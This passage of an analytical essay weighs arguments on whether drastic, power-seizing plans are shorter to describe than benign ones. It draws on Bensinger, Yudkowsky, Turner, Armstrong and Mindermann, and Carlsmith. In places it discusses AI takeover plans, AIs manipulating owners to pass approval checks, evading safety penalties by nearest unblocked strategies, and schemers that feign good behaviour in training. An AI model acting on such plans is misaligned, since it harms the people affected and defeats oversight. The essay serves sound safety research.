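In their largest experiment, 40 people learned the layout of a ten-location town by memorising which places were next to each other, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. Two bottleneck locations joined the two halves of the town, and participants picked these as their first choice 4.4 times as often as the other locations, after an adjustment for chance. Two smaller experiments, with 10 and 21 people, suggested that participants thought of a bottleneck first when planning a route.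 In a fourth, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. When two solutions were equally short, 17 people mostly chose the one that crossed fewer boundaries between the predicted regions, and seven mostly chose the other.

These results fit the theory, but a town with an obvious bottleneck is a weak test because rival theories pick out the same places. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the theories on all 11,117 possible connected maps of eight locations. They also drew 30 of the maps at random and analysed the answers of 806 people. Each participant practised finding routes on one map, then named a subgoal for each of ten journeys, under two wordings of the question. Finally, participants said which location they would choose for instant teleportation.

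The best predictor was *betweenness centrality*, a count of how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations. Among the theories that derive subgoals from a purpose they serve, the best was Correa and colleagues' own, in which people choose subgoals that reduce the time spent searching for a route while keeping the route short. Solway and colleagues' theory predicted the answers better than chance but did worse than the search-time theory on all three questions. Part of the gap may arise because Solway and colleagues' theory divides a map into regions, and Correa and colleagues had to decide which places on the borders should count as subgoals. The study relies mostly on what people said their subgoals were, though those answers matched their earlier routes somewhat more often than chance.

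Betweenness centrality measures how many goals share a step, so the experiments are good evidence that people favour places useful for many journeys. They are weaker evidence that people do so because those places shorten descriptions, since saving search time explains the answers better.

### Reusable steps found by compression

Computer scientists have used this idea to train agents. In *A Compression-Inspired Framework for Macro Discovery*, Garcia, da Silva and Thomas (2017) collected the action sequences from near-optimal solutions to a few related tasks. They compressed these sequences with LZW, which builds a dictionary of recurring strings, and treated each entry as a possible *macro*, a fixed sequence that the agent can select as a single action. They kept a useful and varied subset, and agents with these macros learned new tasks of the same kind faster. The method needs good solutions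 to start from, and a macro runs to its end regardless of what happens along the way.

In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to divide recorded behaviour into skills that can react to events. As in the example of the eight tasks, each use of a skill takes log₂(1/p) bits to describe, where p is that skill's share of all the skills used. A network trained only to reproduce the recordings could do so perfectly by treating each whole recording, or each single action, as one skill, but neither would help with a new task. When the networks were also trained to use fewer bits, they found skills that let agents learn new tasks from fewer attempts.

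However, Jiang and colleagues minimise only the number of bits needed to *name* the skills, leaving out the length of the network that carries them out. This matters for a step like gathering resources, which may have a very short name but a very long definition. If a thousand plans share a 10,000-bit definition, it adds an average of ten bits per plan, plus the name. The description of a single plan drawn at random has to include all 10,000 bits, unless the description language or the given information already contains the definition.

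*instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, argues that general intelligence is possible because real problems share subtasks, and that these shared subtasks also produce instrumental convergence. But it adds that "acquire resources" is not a basic action, and that doing it takes a lot of supporting thought that depends on the detailed structure of the world. The planner bound leaves out this detail only by allowing a search through every possible plan. A system with limited time has to contain the detail or learn it.

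Reuse does not always help, either. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of methods for learning reusable behaviour, says it is still unclear what makes a good way of dividing tasks, and warns that a badly matched one can slow learning or lead to worse policies. For example, a ready-made skill for opening doors saves a robot effort on ordinary doors but may fail on one that sticks. Whether trained networks reuse dangerous strategies in particular is a separate empirical question.

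### A short step in a long plan

A plan that includes gathering resources may not be short to describe, even if that step is. Suppose the six of the technician's eight tasks that begin with renting a server have nothing else in common. Describing the first step takes 0.42 bits, and specifying which of the six continuations follows takes log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, for a total of 3 bits. The plan that begins with ordering a chemical also takes 3 bits, all for its first step. Because six plans share the server step, it takes fewer bits to describe, but the rest of each plan takes more by the same amount.

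In general, the length of a whole plan in such a code depends on the weight of the goals that share the whole plan, however common its first steps are. The random draw in Bensinger's argument is also of whole plans. Convergence on early steps therefore doesn't make drastic plans shorter than benign plans for equally likely goals.

Adding up the lengths of a plan's steps can also overstate the length of the plan, because several steps may share a pattern. Stefansson and Johansson study an agent that trades off the reward from its plan against the plan's Kolmogorov complexity. They prove that dynamic programming, the standard technique of building the best plan from the best plans for its later stages, does not work for this problem. Adding up the steps is therefore an unreliable way to estimate a plan's length, and the estimate can be too high or too low.

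Many goals can share a whole plan if one of its steps is to look up the goal. "Read the task on the card, take control of every computer, then do the task" might serve an enormous number of goals without changing a word, so the sharing bound could imply that the whole plan has a short description. This seems the most promising way to argue from convergence to short drastic plans. But "read the task on the card, ask for whatever it requires, then do it" is just as general, and convergence doesn't determine which of the two is shorter.

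### Useful steps that are harmless

Neither bound depends on how harmful a step is. If six of the technician's eight tasks began with "read the instructions", that step would take 0.42 bits to describe, and so would "seize the laboratory's servers" if six tasks began with that instead. Arbital's examples of convergent strategies include learning valuable facts, transporting energy efficiently and thinking about technology early enough to reuse the results. The LessWrong post adds big matrix multiplications, which are useful for many computing tasks. None of these is drastic by itself, though all of them can be part of a drastic plan.

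Both bounds are also upper limits on description length, so they cannot show that any step, drastic or benign, has a long description. For example, waving both arms is the best first step for hardly any goal, yet its description is short. If a robot has four possible moves, each can be described in at most two bits, so being useful for a thousand goals can shorten a move's description by at most two bits.

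The sharing bound is also difficult to apply to resources because it applies to specific steps. Arbital warns that a specific strategy, like mining resources with pickaxes, is far less likely to be convergent than one phrased in very general terms, like acquiring resources. If 90 per cent of goals call for more energy but divide evenly among 1,000 ways of getting it, each way is best for only 0.09 per cent of goals, and the bound for each rises from 0.15 bits to about 10, plus the constant.

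A random draw is less sensitive to this, because the weights of the 1,000 ways add up. But Bensinger's draw keeps only the plans that produce a brain emulation. Most goals have nothing to do with brains, so the draw excludes most of their best plans, no matter how many resources those plans involve seizing. The share of drastic plans among those that remain could be well above or well below 90 per cent.

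Arbital does give a reason to expect the widely shared steps to be drastic. To be convergent, a step has to beat the alternatives as well as help, in the way that a $400 plane ticket to San Francisco beats a $20,000 one. Suppose a superintelligent AI that wants paperclips could make 10⁵⁵ of them by expanding as fast as possible and ignoring the law. Arbital rejects lawful trade as a convergent strategy unless trading with people and respecting their property would yield at least as many. Several theorems address how often a randomly chosen reward function favours gaining power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is "at least an element of truth" in calling power a convergent goal, but that this might have limited value for prediction, since it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

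The paperclip case also depends on searching for the *best* plan. A goal such as building one brain emulation can be met well enough by plans that are not the best. The planner bound also applies to the first good-enough plan the search finds, since a rule to stop there adds only a few bits. If that plan is benign, the upper bound on its description length is only a few bits higher than the bound for a drastic plan with the highest chance of success.

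## The view that benign plans are just as short

Benign plans also seem to have an advantage, because refraining from something usually has a short description. A plan that does nothing can be a single instruction to halt. "Stop when the emulation runs" and "ask the owner before using a computer" are hardly longer.

Doing nothing is a short plan, but it almost never achieves a hard goal such as producing a brain emulation. Stopping and asking are more useful because a plan can combine them with real work. Suppose it takes 50 bits to write "before each step, ask everyone it affects, and continue only if they agree". Those bits can go in front of any plan, so every plan has a cautious version that is about 50 bits longer. But the cautious version of a break-in would normally fail because the owners would say no.

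Asking works better inside a search. Suppose the earlier search program, which outputs the first action sequence that reaches the goal, also applies a *safety limit*, a test that only benign plans pass. If any benign plan reaches the goal, then

K(benign plan | E) ≤ K(g) + K(safety limit | E) + a constant,

where g is the goal and E is the description of the environment. A short safety limit therefore guarantees a benign plan that is not much longer than the goal.

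A drastic plan may also need instructions that a benign one can leave out. Someone who rents a data centre can rely on its staff to keep the power on, replace broken machines and stop intruders. The staff are part of the environment, so the plan doesn't have to describe what they do. Someone who seizes the data centre loses their help and has to deal with owners who unplug machines, change passwords and call the police. If the plan needed 40 bits for each of 30 kinds of resistance, it would be 1,200 bits longer. This is one reason to suspect, as a commenter on MIRI's essay did, that a takeover plan would be longer than a harmless one.

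However, a program that can carry out years of brain research must already be good at solving unexpected problems. The same skill might work on locked doors and angry owners, and then "get round anyone who interferes" could replace the whole list of contingencies. The argument about contingencies is therefore strongest for plans with every step written out, and those plans are unlikely to be drawn at random if a learning program can do the same job.

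### Pointing to what people value

A plan can keep a safety limit short by referring to things that already exist rather than spelling out everything people care about, much as the earlier plan could copy a password instead of containing it. If the computer has access to a library of about a million documents, the plan can tell it to obey a particular legal code in that library. The legal code may contain millions of bits, but identifying it among the documents takes only about 20. A plan could also identify a person to consult by a ten-digit phone number, which takes about 33 bits no matter how complicated the person is.

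Human values may also be simpler than a list of them suggests. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx argues that they have a structure that would let an AI predict the rest from a limited sample. If so, a limit could consist of a sample and a rule for extending it, without covering every case separately.

### The hidden complexity of wishes

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives the best-known argument that a safe limit takes a long description. In its thought experiment, your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you are in a wheelchair, unable to reach her. You have an Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you hold up a photograph to let its scanners pick out your mother's body, and you set the chance of a reset to fall as she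 gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body high into the air, which meets the condition because it moves her away from the centre.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that without the pump, a rescue by firefighters is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. The rescue would leave your mother 30 metres from the centre, and the pump keeps such a future one time in a billion. The explosion would throw her 200 metres, and the pump keeps that future one time in a thousand. The extra distance makes the pump a million times as likely to keep the explosion, so the explosion ends up 100 times as likely as the rescue. If the pump had required only that she be outside, at any distance, the rescue would have remained 10,000 times as likely.

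In Yudkowsky's story, if you amend the wish to rule out futures in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume, your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Falls like this happen in ordinary fires, so asking only that she be outside would not reliably prevent them either. The pump also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it almost certainly resets any future in which someone presses the button. But as you reach for it, a burning beam falls on you. Plans that ask first can fail in a similar way, because "do nothing the owner objects to" permits anything once the owner is dead, and a deceived owner may not object either.

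Each patch records one more judgment about what matters, and Yudkowsky thinks the list would keep growing until it covered every possible course of events. A finite message could describe all the judgments a person would make, but he argues that it would not be small: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note added in 2024, he explains that the essay is about the complexity of human values, which affects how hard it is to make an AI want the right thing. He did not mean that a superintelligent AI could not predict what people value.

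Yudkowsky's argument concerns the length of a wish that would be safe however the pump fulfilled it, and a benign plan can be much shorter than such a wish. For example, "Carry her down the back stairs" doesn't specify what a mother's life is worth. A plan can even be benign by luck. If the first benign plan is the millionth success that a search finds, then "the millionth success" describes it, and the number takes fewer than 30 bits. Identifying that number would require checking the plans for harm, but a random draw could still pick it. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that people can reliably *select* benign plans than to doubt that benign plans are short.

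The deaths in the story also differ from a takeover because an exploding gas main gives nobody more control. The pump's solution is therefore harmful but not drastic. A limit that rules out only gains in control might be much shorter than one that rules out every serious harm, but a plan has to satisfy both to be benign.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a further weakness of patches. If a penalty excludes a system's top-ranked plan, the system may next choose the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. The same thing happens when plans are drawn at random. Suppose the shortest successful drastic plan takes 100 bits, and 1,000 variants of it, with different dates or targets, take 110 bits each. Together the variants have 1,000/1,024 of the shortest plan's weight, so banning that plan removes only about half of their combined weight. Removing the rest requires a test that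 covers the whole family, such as whether the owner of each computer has agreed to its use.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

A plan might involve inferring what people want from their behaviour, instead of asking them, and using the result as a limit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a preference for simple explanations would not be enough to make this inference correctly.

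They suppose that an observer already knows a person's policy, π, which gives the person's action in every situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Consider a smoker who keeps smoking but says she wants to stop. A reasonable explanation is that she values her health and finds it hard to resist a cigarette. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour:

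- She wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner outputs the policy π whatever the reward function is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for the action that π picks and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does. Her reward is −1 for the action that π picks and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

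Their theorem, which they state informally, is that some degenerate pairs are simpler than the reasonable pair, and that another pair with the opposite reward function is about as simple as the reasonable one.

The proof begins with the shortest pair that explains the behaviour, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, and a few short instructions turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. In a language where these conversions add at most c bits,

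K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest pair) + c.

So no explanation can be more than c bits shorter than a degenerate one. The opposite reward function, −R, also produces π when paired with a reversed planner −p, defined by −p(R) = p(−R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The two minus signs change the length by at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the result can fail in a language designed to favour the reasonable pair.

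This proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible, but not that the reasonable pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give several arguments. A reasonable explanation has to include the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and individuals change their minds. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer desires from behaviour.

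One reply is that a reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest. If people act on their desires in a biased way, describing the desires and the biases may be the most compact way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to contain the policy. This reply is compatible with the proof and with most of the evidence that human biases are complicated.

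A good answer to this reply is that the reasonable pair determines how far the smoker falls short of her own aims in every situation, while the degenerate pairs make this shortfall either zero or the same at every step. The reasonable pair must therefore be at least as long, up to a constant, as the shortest program that outputs both the policy and the shortfalls. If the shortfalls don't follow from the policy in some simple way, the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Nobody has found a simple way to derive the shortfalls from the policy, or shown that none exists.

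Another reply is that the same argument would undermine physics. A theory consisting of an empty universe and a law that lists every event in history would be only slightly longer than the shortest theory that generates those events, yet physicists do well by preferring simple theories. However, physicists can test their theories on situations they haven't yet observed. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows what the smoker would do in every situation, so more observations of her behaviour could not settle what she wants.

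Asking her doesn't settle it either, because her answer is part of her behaviour, and we would have to assume that it was sincere. Looking inside her head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She might want his money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confidence that he will probably win. Both procedures lead her to stay in, but an observer who could read them and knew what each variable meant could tell them apart.

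Counting running time does not fix the problem with preferring simplicity, since the planner that ignores the reward function runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other odd pairs would take their place. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and they hope a small set will be enough. A plan to infer the limit from behaviour has to include these assumptions, unless the computer already has them. A plan to ask the owner's permission does not need them, because it relies on what the owner says.

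### Both costs in one ledger

Suppose that two plans share n bits of instructions. The benign plan adds a safety limit of k bits, and the drastic plan adds a route to control of j bits. Their weights are 2^(−(n + k)) and 2^(−(n + j)), so

drastic weight ÷ benign weight = 2^(k − j).

If k = 20 and j = 12, the drastic plan has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight of the benign one. Twenty bits is enough to choose a rulebook from a million documents, and 12 bits is enough to choose one of 4,096 known ways of breaking into a computer. Swapping the two values gives the benign plan the same advantage. As before, the odds also depend on the plans' chances of success and on how many limits or routes there are to choose from.

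| k | j | Other conditions | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | None | 256 to 1 for drastic |
| 12 | 20 | None | 256 to 1 for benign |
| 12 | 20 | Benign plan works 1 time in 1,000, drastic plan always works | About 4 to 1 for drastic |
| 20 | 12 | 256 different safety limits would each work | Even |

The main disagreement is about which plan needs the extra instructions. Yudkowsky's argument suggests that an unrestricted search for a way to reach the goal would usually find a harmful plan, so people would have to add k bits to avoid it. If that plan is also drastic, j is close to zero. But for an easy goal like getting a cup of coffee, the first plan a search finds might be to walk to a café. In that case k is close to zero, and j is the number of bits needed to add a takeover. The case for short benign plans is therefore strongest when ordinary, cooperative methods work, which they might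 not for a goal like emulating a brain within a month.

To measure k and j in a real case, someone would have to fix the description language and decide what information the computer has that doesn't count towards a plan's length. They would then have to write two complete plans that reach the same goal with similar chances of success, and check that the benign one avoids serious harm. They could get rough lengths from a language model, as Bauwens and colleagues suggest. But the model might give a high probability to the words "take over the data centre" without containing any workable way to do it, and the measured length would then leave out most of the plan.

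### What the computer already knows

On a bare computer, k could be enormous, because the safety limit would have to define people, ownership and consent before it could require the plan to respect them. Even if the computer had a complete physical description of the world, the plan would still need instructions for finding people, because the description would list particles without marking which ones make up a person.

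A system trained on human writing already has a rough concept of an owner. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4, then a leading language model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and do so in words that people can check. He expected that people could soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function". One commenter reduces the idea to a short instruction: "now call GPT and ask it what's good".

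Another commenter objects that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves AI safety. Others reply that the comparison is unfair because a stranger would be slower than a superintelligent AI and would know little about the decision. A language model built into the AI could share the AI's knowledge and follow its reasoning. Their reply supports the view that k can be small, because both the instruction and the judgments it produces would use information the system already has.

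Yudkowsky's side emphasises that getting an AI to predict human values is different from getting it to share them. This is a serious objection to the idea that language models make AI safe by default, but it is less relevant to the length of a plan. A plan that tells the system to consult a model of human judgment can be short even if nobody knows how to train a system that would choose it.

Human writing also makes drastic plans shorter. It includes crime reports, security manuals and histories of coups, so a system trained on it needs fewer bits to specify a break-in. Suppose k and j are 50,000 and 30,000 bits on a bare computer but 20 and 12 bits for a language model. The drastic plan still has the larger weight, but its advantage falls from a factor of 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 256, so 256 equally good safety limits would make the odds even.

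### Pointers that are wrong or change

A short pointer to human values is useful only if it points to the right thing. "What people want", "what people would approve" and "what a language model would call good" are all short, but they can lead to very different outcomes. *The Pointers Problem*, a post by John Wentworth, describes an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a distant country that none of the pictures show, so the person ranks it as highly as if there were no genocide. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* explains that an AI relying on such rankings would optimise for people's *estimates* of their values, and would treat suffering that nobody could see as acceptable.

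In the 2025 discussion *Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved*, Wentworth also argues that if human-like answers were enough to make a wish safe, one could ask a human. He thinks people understand their own wishes too poorly for their answers to be a safe target. A language model can avoid the problem by solving tasks the way people do, but that protection may disappear when someone uses the model differently. In his example, many copies of a model work together like a large organisation. The copies in charge of the fire have no information that anyone is inside the house, so they collapse it to smother the flames.

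A pointer can also be correct when the plan begins and go wrong later. If the limit is whatever the owner approves, a plan could satisfy it by changing the owner through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can have this incentive even with the right reward function. If a person is not fully rational, she gets less of what she wants by making her own choices than she would if the AI made her act perfectly. An AI that maximised her reward function would therefore gain by overriding her, unless that function also gave enough weight to her making her own decisions.

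One remedy is to refer to what the owner approved on a particular date before the plan began. Picking one day out of a century takes about 15 bits, which would raise k in the ledger from 12 to 27. With j still at 20, odds of 256 to 1 for the benign plan would become odds of 128 to 1 for the drastic one. A fixed record also can't cover situations nobody had thought of, such as how to treat the emulated brain once it is running, so the plan would need a rule for extending the record to new cases. According to an Arbital page that Barnett quotes, a rule that worked out human values from all the available evidence could plausibly be much shorter than the values themselves, but by 2017 nobody had proposed a formal version that survived criticism.

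## The view that the method of choosing plans decides the matter

A benign plan might be very short, but that only helps if the AI chooses it. In January 2026 Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who wrote his doctorate on instrumental convergence, argued that whether instrumental convergence occurs depends on how the AI chooses plans. His post *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* answers a remark by Zack M. Davis that instrumental convergence is "a fact about reality", meaning the space of possible plans, and not about AI psychology. Turner treats Bensinger's random draw as a more detailed version of the same idea. He replies that no set of plans is dangerous by itself. "Most successful plans are drastic" has no meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each plan, and any weighting, whether it treats all plans equally or favors short ones, is an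 assumption about how an AI comes up with plans and chooses one.

Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. He accepts that the world limits what any plan can achieve. He imagines having a few minutes in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to a room of bananas and the other to a room of apples. No plan gets him both fruits, whatever he wants and however he thinks, but the hallway doesn't determine which door he takes.

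Turner also thinks that Davis and Bensinger use the wrong name for their claim. Instrumental convergence means that most *goals* give an AI reason to take similar actions, such as seeking power. Their claim is about most *plans* that achieve one hard goal, and Turner calls it *success-conditioned convergence*. Either can be true without the other. Nearly every plan for conquering a country would be drastic even if most other goals gave no reason to seek power. Conversely, seizing a power station might be the best first step for a hundred different goals even if each goal also had thousands of harmless plans that worked well enough.

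Thorstad finds a similar gap within instrumental convergence itself. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Bensinger can correctly reply that his random draw involves no agent and so no scruples, but he then needs a reason to expect a real AI's choice of plans to roughly resemble the draw.

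### What a safety limit costs

Turner compares two ways of choosing. A pure success maximiser picks

the plan p, out of all possible plans, with the highest chance of success.

The alternative has a safety limit, which Turner assumes is correct for the sake of argument, so it never picks a dangerous plan. This makes it less likely to succeed, and Turner calls the difference in the chance of success the *alignment tax*. The world determines the size of the tax, but whether an AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on the AI.

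Suppose there are only two plans for getting enough computers. Seizing them takes 110 bits to describe and works 90 per cent of the time. Renting them takes 105 bits and works 60 per cent of the time. The success maximiser always seizes the computers, and the safe chooser always rents them, at a tax of 30 percentage points. Bensinger's draw picks renting about 21 times as often as seizing (2⁵ × 0.6 ÷ 0.9). The drastic plan is therefore chosen every time, never, or about one time in 22, depending on the method.

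Turner considers three levels of the tax:

- *As high as possible.* There is no safe way to succeed, so the danger lies in trying at all. His example of such a task is torturing everyone forever. He doesn't think that Davis or Bensinger would put brain emulation in this group.
- *Zero.* Safe plans are easy to find, so any danger comes purely from how the AI chooses.
- *In between.* The world sets the terms of the trade between safety and success, and the AI's psychology determines which trade it makes.

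The tax is a good measure for a success maximiser but a poor one for a random draw, which also depends on plan length. Suppose seizing and renting both always worked, and the plan to seize were five bits shorter. The tax would be zero, but the draw would still favour seizing by 32 to 1. Turner says that people who think the danger comes from the task implicitly assume a success maximiser. Later in the post, he correctly describes Bensinger's method as a length-weighted draw with the failures rejected. Evidence that an AI would use one of these methods is not evidence about the other.

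This view also assumes that the safety limit is correct. If the limit is imperfect, the proportion of drastic plans can matter a great deal, even for an AI that is trying to avoid them. Turner suggests that an honest AI with an imperfect limit might refuse dangerous plans and keep looking until it found a safe one that worked. But the more dangerous plans it meets on the way, the more likely it is to accept one by mistake. Suppose its search turns up 1,000 successful drastic plans for each successful benign one, and the limit always lets benign plans through. If the limit also lets through one drastic plan in 100, the AI is ten times as likely to end up with a drastic plan as with a benign one. If it lets through one in 100,000, the AI is 100 times as likely to end up with a benign plan.

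Turner says that someone could validly conjecture that optimising hard for success produces, by default, AIs that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. This is close to what Bensinger fears, but it is a prediction about what training produces. One could also argue that companies will prefer AIs that maximise success because those AIs earn more. Turner replies that this argument is about economic competition and that it also needs a view of how AIs trade safety against success.

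Thorstad gives a small piece of evidence about how one real system chooses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would do this for the same goal. It refused and replied that the aim was to save lives without causing needless harm. A pure success maximiser would not reason like that. But Thorstad gave the model the objectionable plan and asked for its opinion, and judging a plan that way is much easier than noticing the harm in a plan of its own while under pressure to succeed.

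### The gas-container reply

The best reply to Turner comes from the commenter who compared programs to gas particles. The commenter grants that a different kind of AI could in principle choose differently, just as a fast enough device could trap most of the gas on one side of the door, but thinks this mere possibility is a weak response to a claim about most programs.

The commenter's version uses uniformly random Python programs of a fixed, very long length, which keeps much of Bensinger's preference for short programs. Suppose that every string is 1,000 bits long and the computer ignores whatever comes after the end of the program. A 20-bit program then leaves 980 bits free, so it accounts for 2⁹⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, a share of 2⁻²⁰, which is also its weight in a simplicity-weighted prior. Python programs can also contain ignored text, in comments, so weighting all long programs equally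 favours short working parts without assuming that preference at the start.

Turner replies that, whatever the facts about programs, it is wrong to locate the problem in the space of programs themselves and not in how people generate distributions over them. He adds that how much psychology explains depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter agrees that if such a program killed everyone, the way people had generated the distribution would be at fault. But the commenter thinks it might also be fine to blame the space of programs, on the unstated assumption that programs are counted equally or weighted by length, just as people blame the space of gas arrangements without mentioning how they count them.

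Both now accept that a distribution is needed. They still disagree about whether the plain count is a good first guess at what real AI development would produce, though the commenter takes no firm position.

If a method of choosing never makes any outcome more than R times as likely as the plain count does, it can't make a rare class of outcomes more than R times as likely either. For a million gas particles, only a method with an R above 10²⁰⁰⁰ could make the lopsided arrangements likely. Closing a door with no information about where the particles are has an R far below that. But if one successful plan in 1,000 is benign, a method that made each benign plan 1,000 times as likely relative to each drastic one would make the odds about even.

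Training can exert far more selection than a person closing a door blindly. There are about 2⁴⁷⁵ strings of 100 letters and spaces. If English takes about one bit per character, a good language model gives a typical English passage of that length a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is 2³⁷⁵ times its probability under a uniform draw. Most of this selection is against gibberish, and it doesn't follow that training selects as strongly against drastic plans. But the plain count could be badly wrong about a trained system, even though it works for a gas. Turner and the commenter are both right, since neither the count alone nor the mere possibility of safe selection proves much.

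### Is training a random draw?

In 2023, people had a similar argument about how neural networks are made. A network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, which can number in the billions. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, changes them in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors on its training examples. In response to an early version of Bensinger's essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that training this way is nothing like picking at random from all networks with a low loss. He also thought human plans count against Bensinger. They come from a brain that evolution and learning shaped, and Bensinger himself says they don't resemble random draws.

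One commenter replied that the research Pope cited showed at most that training favours some low-loss networks, such as those whose parameters can change slightly without hurting performance. Training would still be a random draw, only with a different bias. Another commenter said that training strongly favours simple networks, so it would be more accurate to call it a random draw from the *simple* low-loss networks.

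Pope answered, correctly, that any training process can be described in this way, whatever its preferences. Even a method that produced the same network every time would count as a draw from a distribution with all its weight on that network. To support a prediction of doom, he said, the argument has to specify what the preferences are and how they differ from those of human learning. One of Bensinger's defenders then offered a version that does so, arguing that human plans have special features that come from biology and culture, that artificial networks will lack those features, and that their plans will therefore be very different from ours and probably dangerous. Pope's side replied that networks trained on human writing pick up human-like preferences, at least partly. This is a real disagreement, but it is about how closely AIs resemble people, not about the length of plans.

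The discussion also showed that two kinds of simplicity had been conflated. Bensinger's draw favours short plans, whereas training may favour simple networks, which are programs that find plans. One participant noted that these preferences are very different. A simple network that searches well could produce a plan with thousands of intricate steps, and a large, untidy one could produce "ask a lawyer". So evidence that training favours simple networks doesn't show that the networks will favour short plans.

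In 2024 Pope and Nora Belrose extended the objection to counting arguments in general. Their main example was *overfitting*, which happens when a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. The vast majority of functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers elsewhere, so counting functions would lead one to expect networks to overfit nearly always. For example, if a network trained to sort pictures into two groups were given 100 new pictures, and all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of sorting them were equally likely, it would have less than one chance in 10¹⁶ of getting 90 or more right. Real networks often do that well. Pope and Belrose concluded that similar counts of possible AI goals give no evidence that an AI will turn out to be dangerous.

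Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher whose arguments they had criticised, answered that they should have counted programs instead of functions. A simple function then gets far more weight because many more programs compute it. Among the 1,000-bit strings, for example, a rule with a 20-bit program has 2¹⁰⁰ times the share of a rule whose only program takes 120 bits. If the true way of sorting the pictures is the simpler rule, this count predicts that the network will do well on new pictures.

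Hubinger's answer keeps counting as a method but makes the result depend on what one counts, which is much the same as Turner's complaint about plans. In an undated comment, Turner says that counting arguments are invalid unless grounded in "the neural net prior", meaning the tendencies that networks have before they learn from data. On one account, training is roughly equivalent to giving networks random settings and keeping the ones that fit the data. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, cites work by Chris Mingard suggesting that these random settings already favour simple functions, though Carlsmith has not investigated it in depth. If that is right, training resembles a simplicity-weighted draw of networks, but nobody has shown that it also resembles a simplicity-weighted draw of plans.

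### When "simple" only means "likely"

Carlsmith warns against a use of the word "simple" that can make any of these arguments look stronger than it is. Suppose half the people in a town are men, and each resident is equally likely to have committed a murder. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of one half, so it takes one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable and takes more bits. One could call the first hypothesis simpler, but this would mean only that it is more probable, which Carlsmith calls *trivial simplicity*. He contrasts this with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, which is a substantive claim because it measures simplicity separately from probability.

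Similarly, if an AI chooses drastic plans three times out of four, "the plan is drastic" takes 0.42 bits to encode and "the plan is not drastic" takes 2. If the AI is retrained to choose drastic plans one time in four, the two code lengths swap, although every plan is as long as before. Anyone who defined "simple" by these code lengths could truthfully say, both before and after retraining, that the AI favours simple plans, but that would not help predict which plans it will choose.

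Bensinger's argument avoids this as he states it, because the length of a plan in an existing formal language doesn't depend on how often an AI chooses it. The argument would become trivial if someone first estimated that most successful plans are drastic and then called drastic plans "simple" on that basis. Carlsmith describes a similar slip in arguments about *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. If many goals would lead an AI to scheme, a random draw from all possible AIs might well produce a schemer. But that would be because schemers are numerous, and any particular schemer could be more complicated than any particular honest AI.

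The view that benign plans are short can also become circular when length is measured by a language model's probabilities. If a cautious model gives "ask the owner first" a high probability, that plan is short by this measure. Saying that the model will choose the plan *because* it is short then only repeats that the model gives it a high probability. The measure is more informative when the lengths come from one model and the prediction is about a different system, or about the same system after further training.

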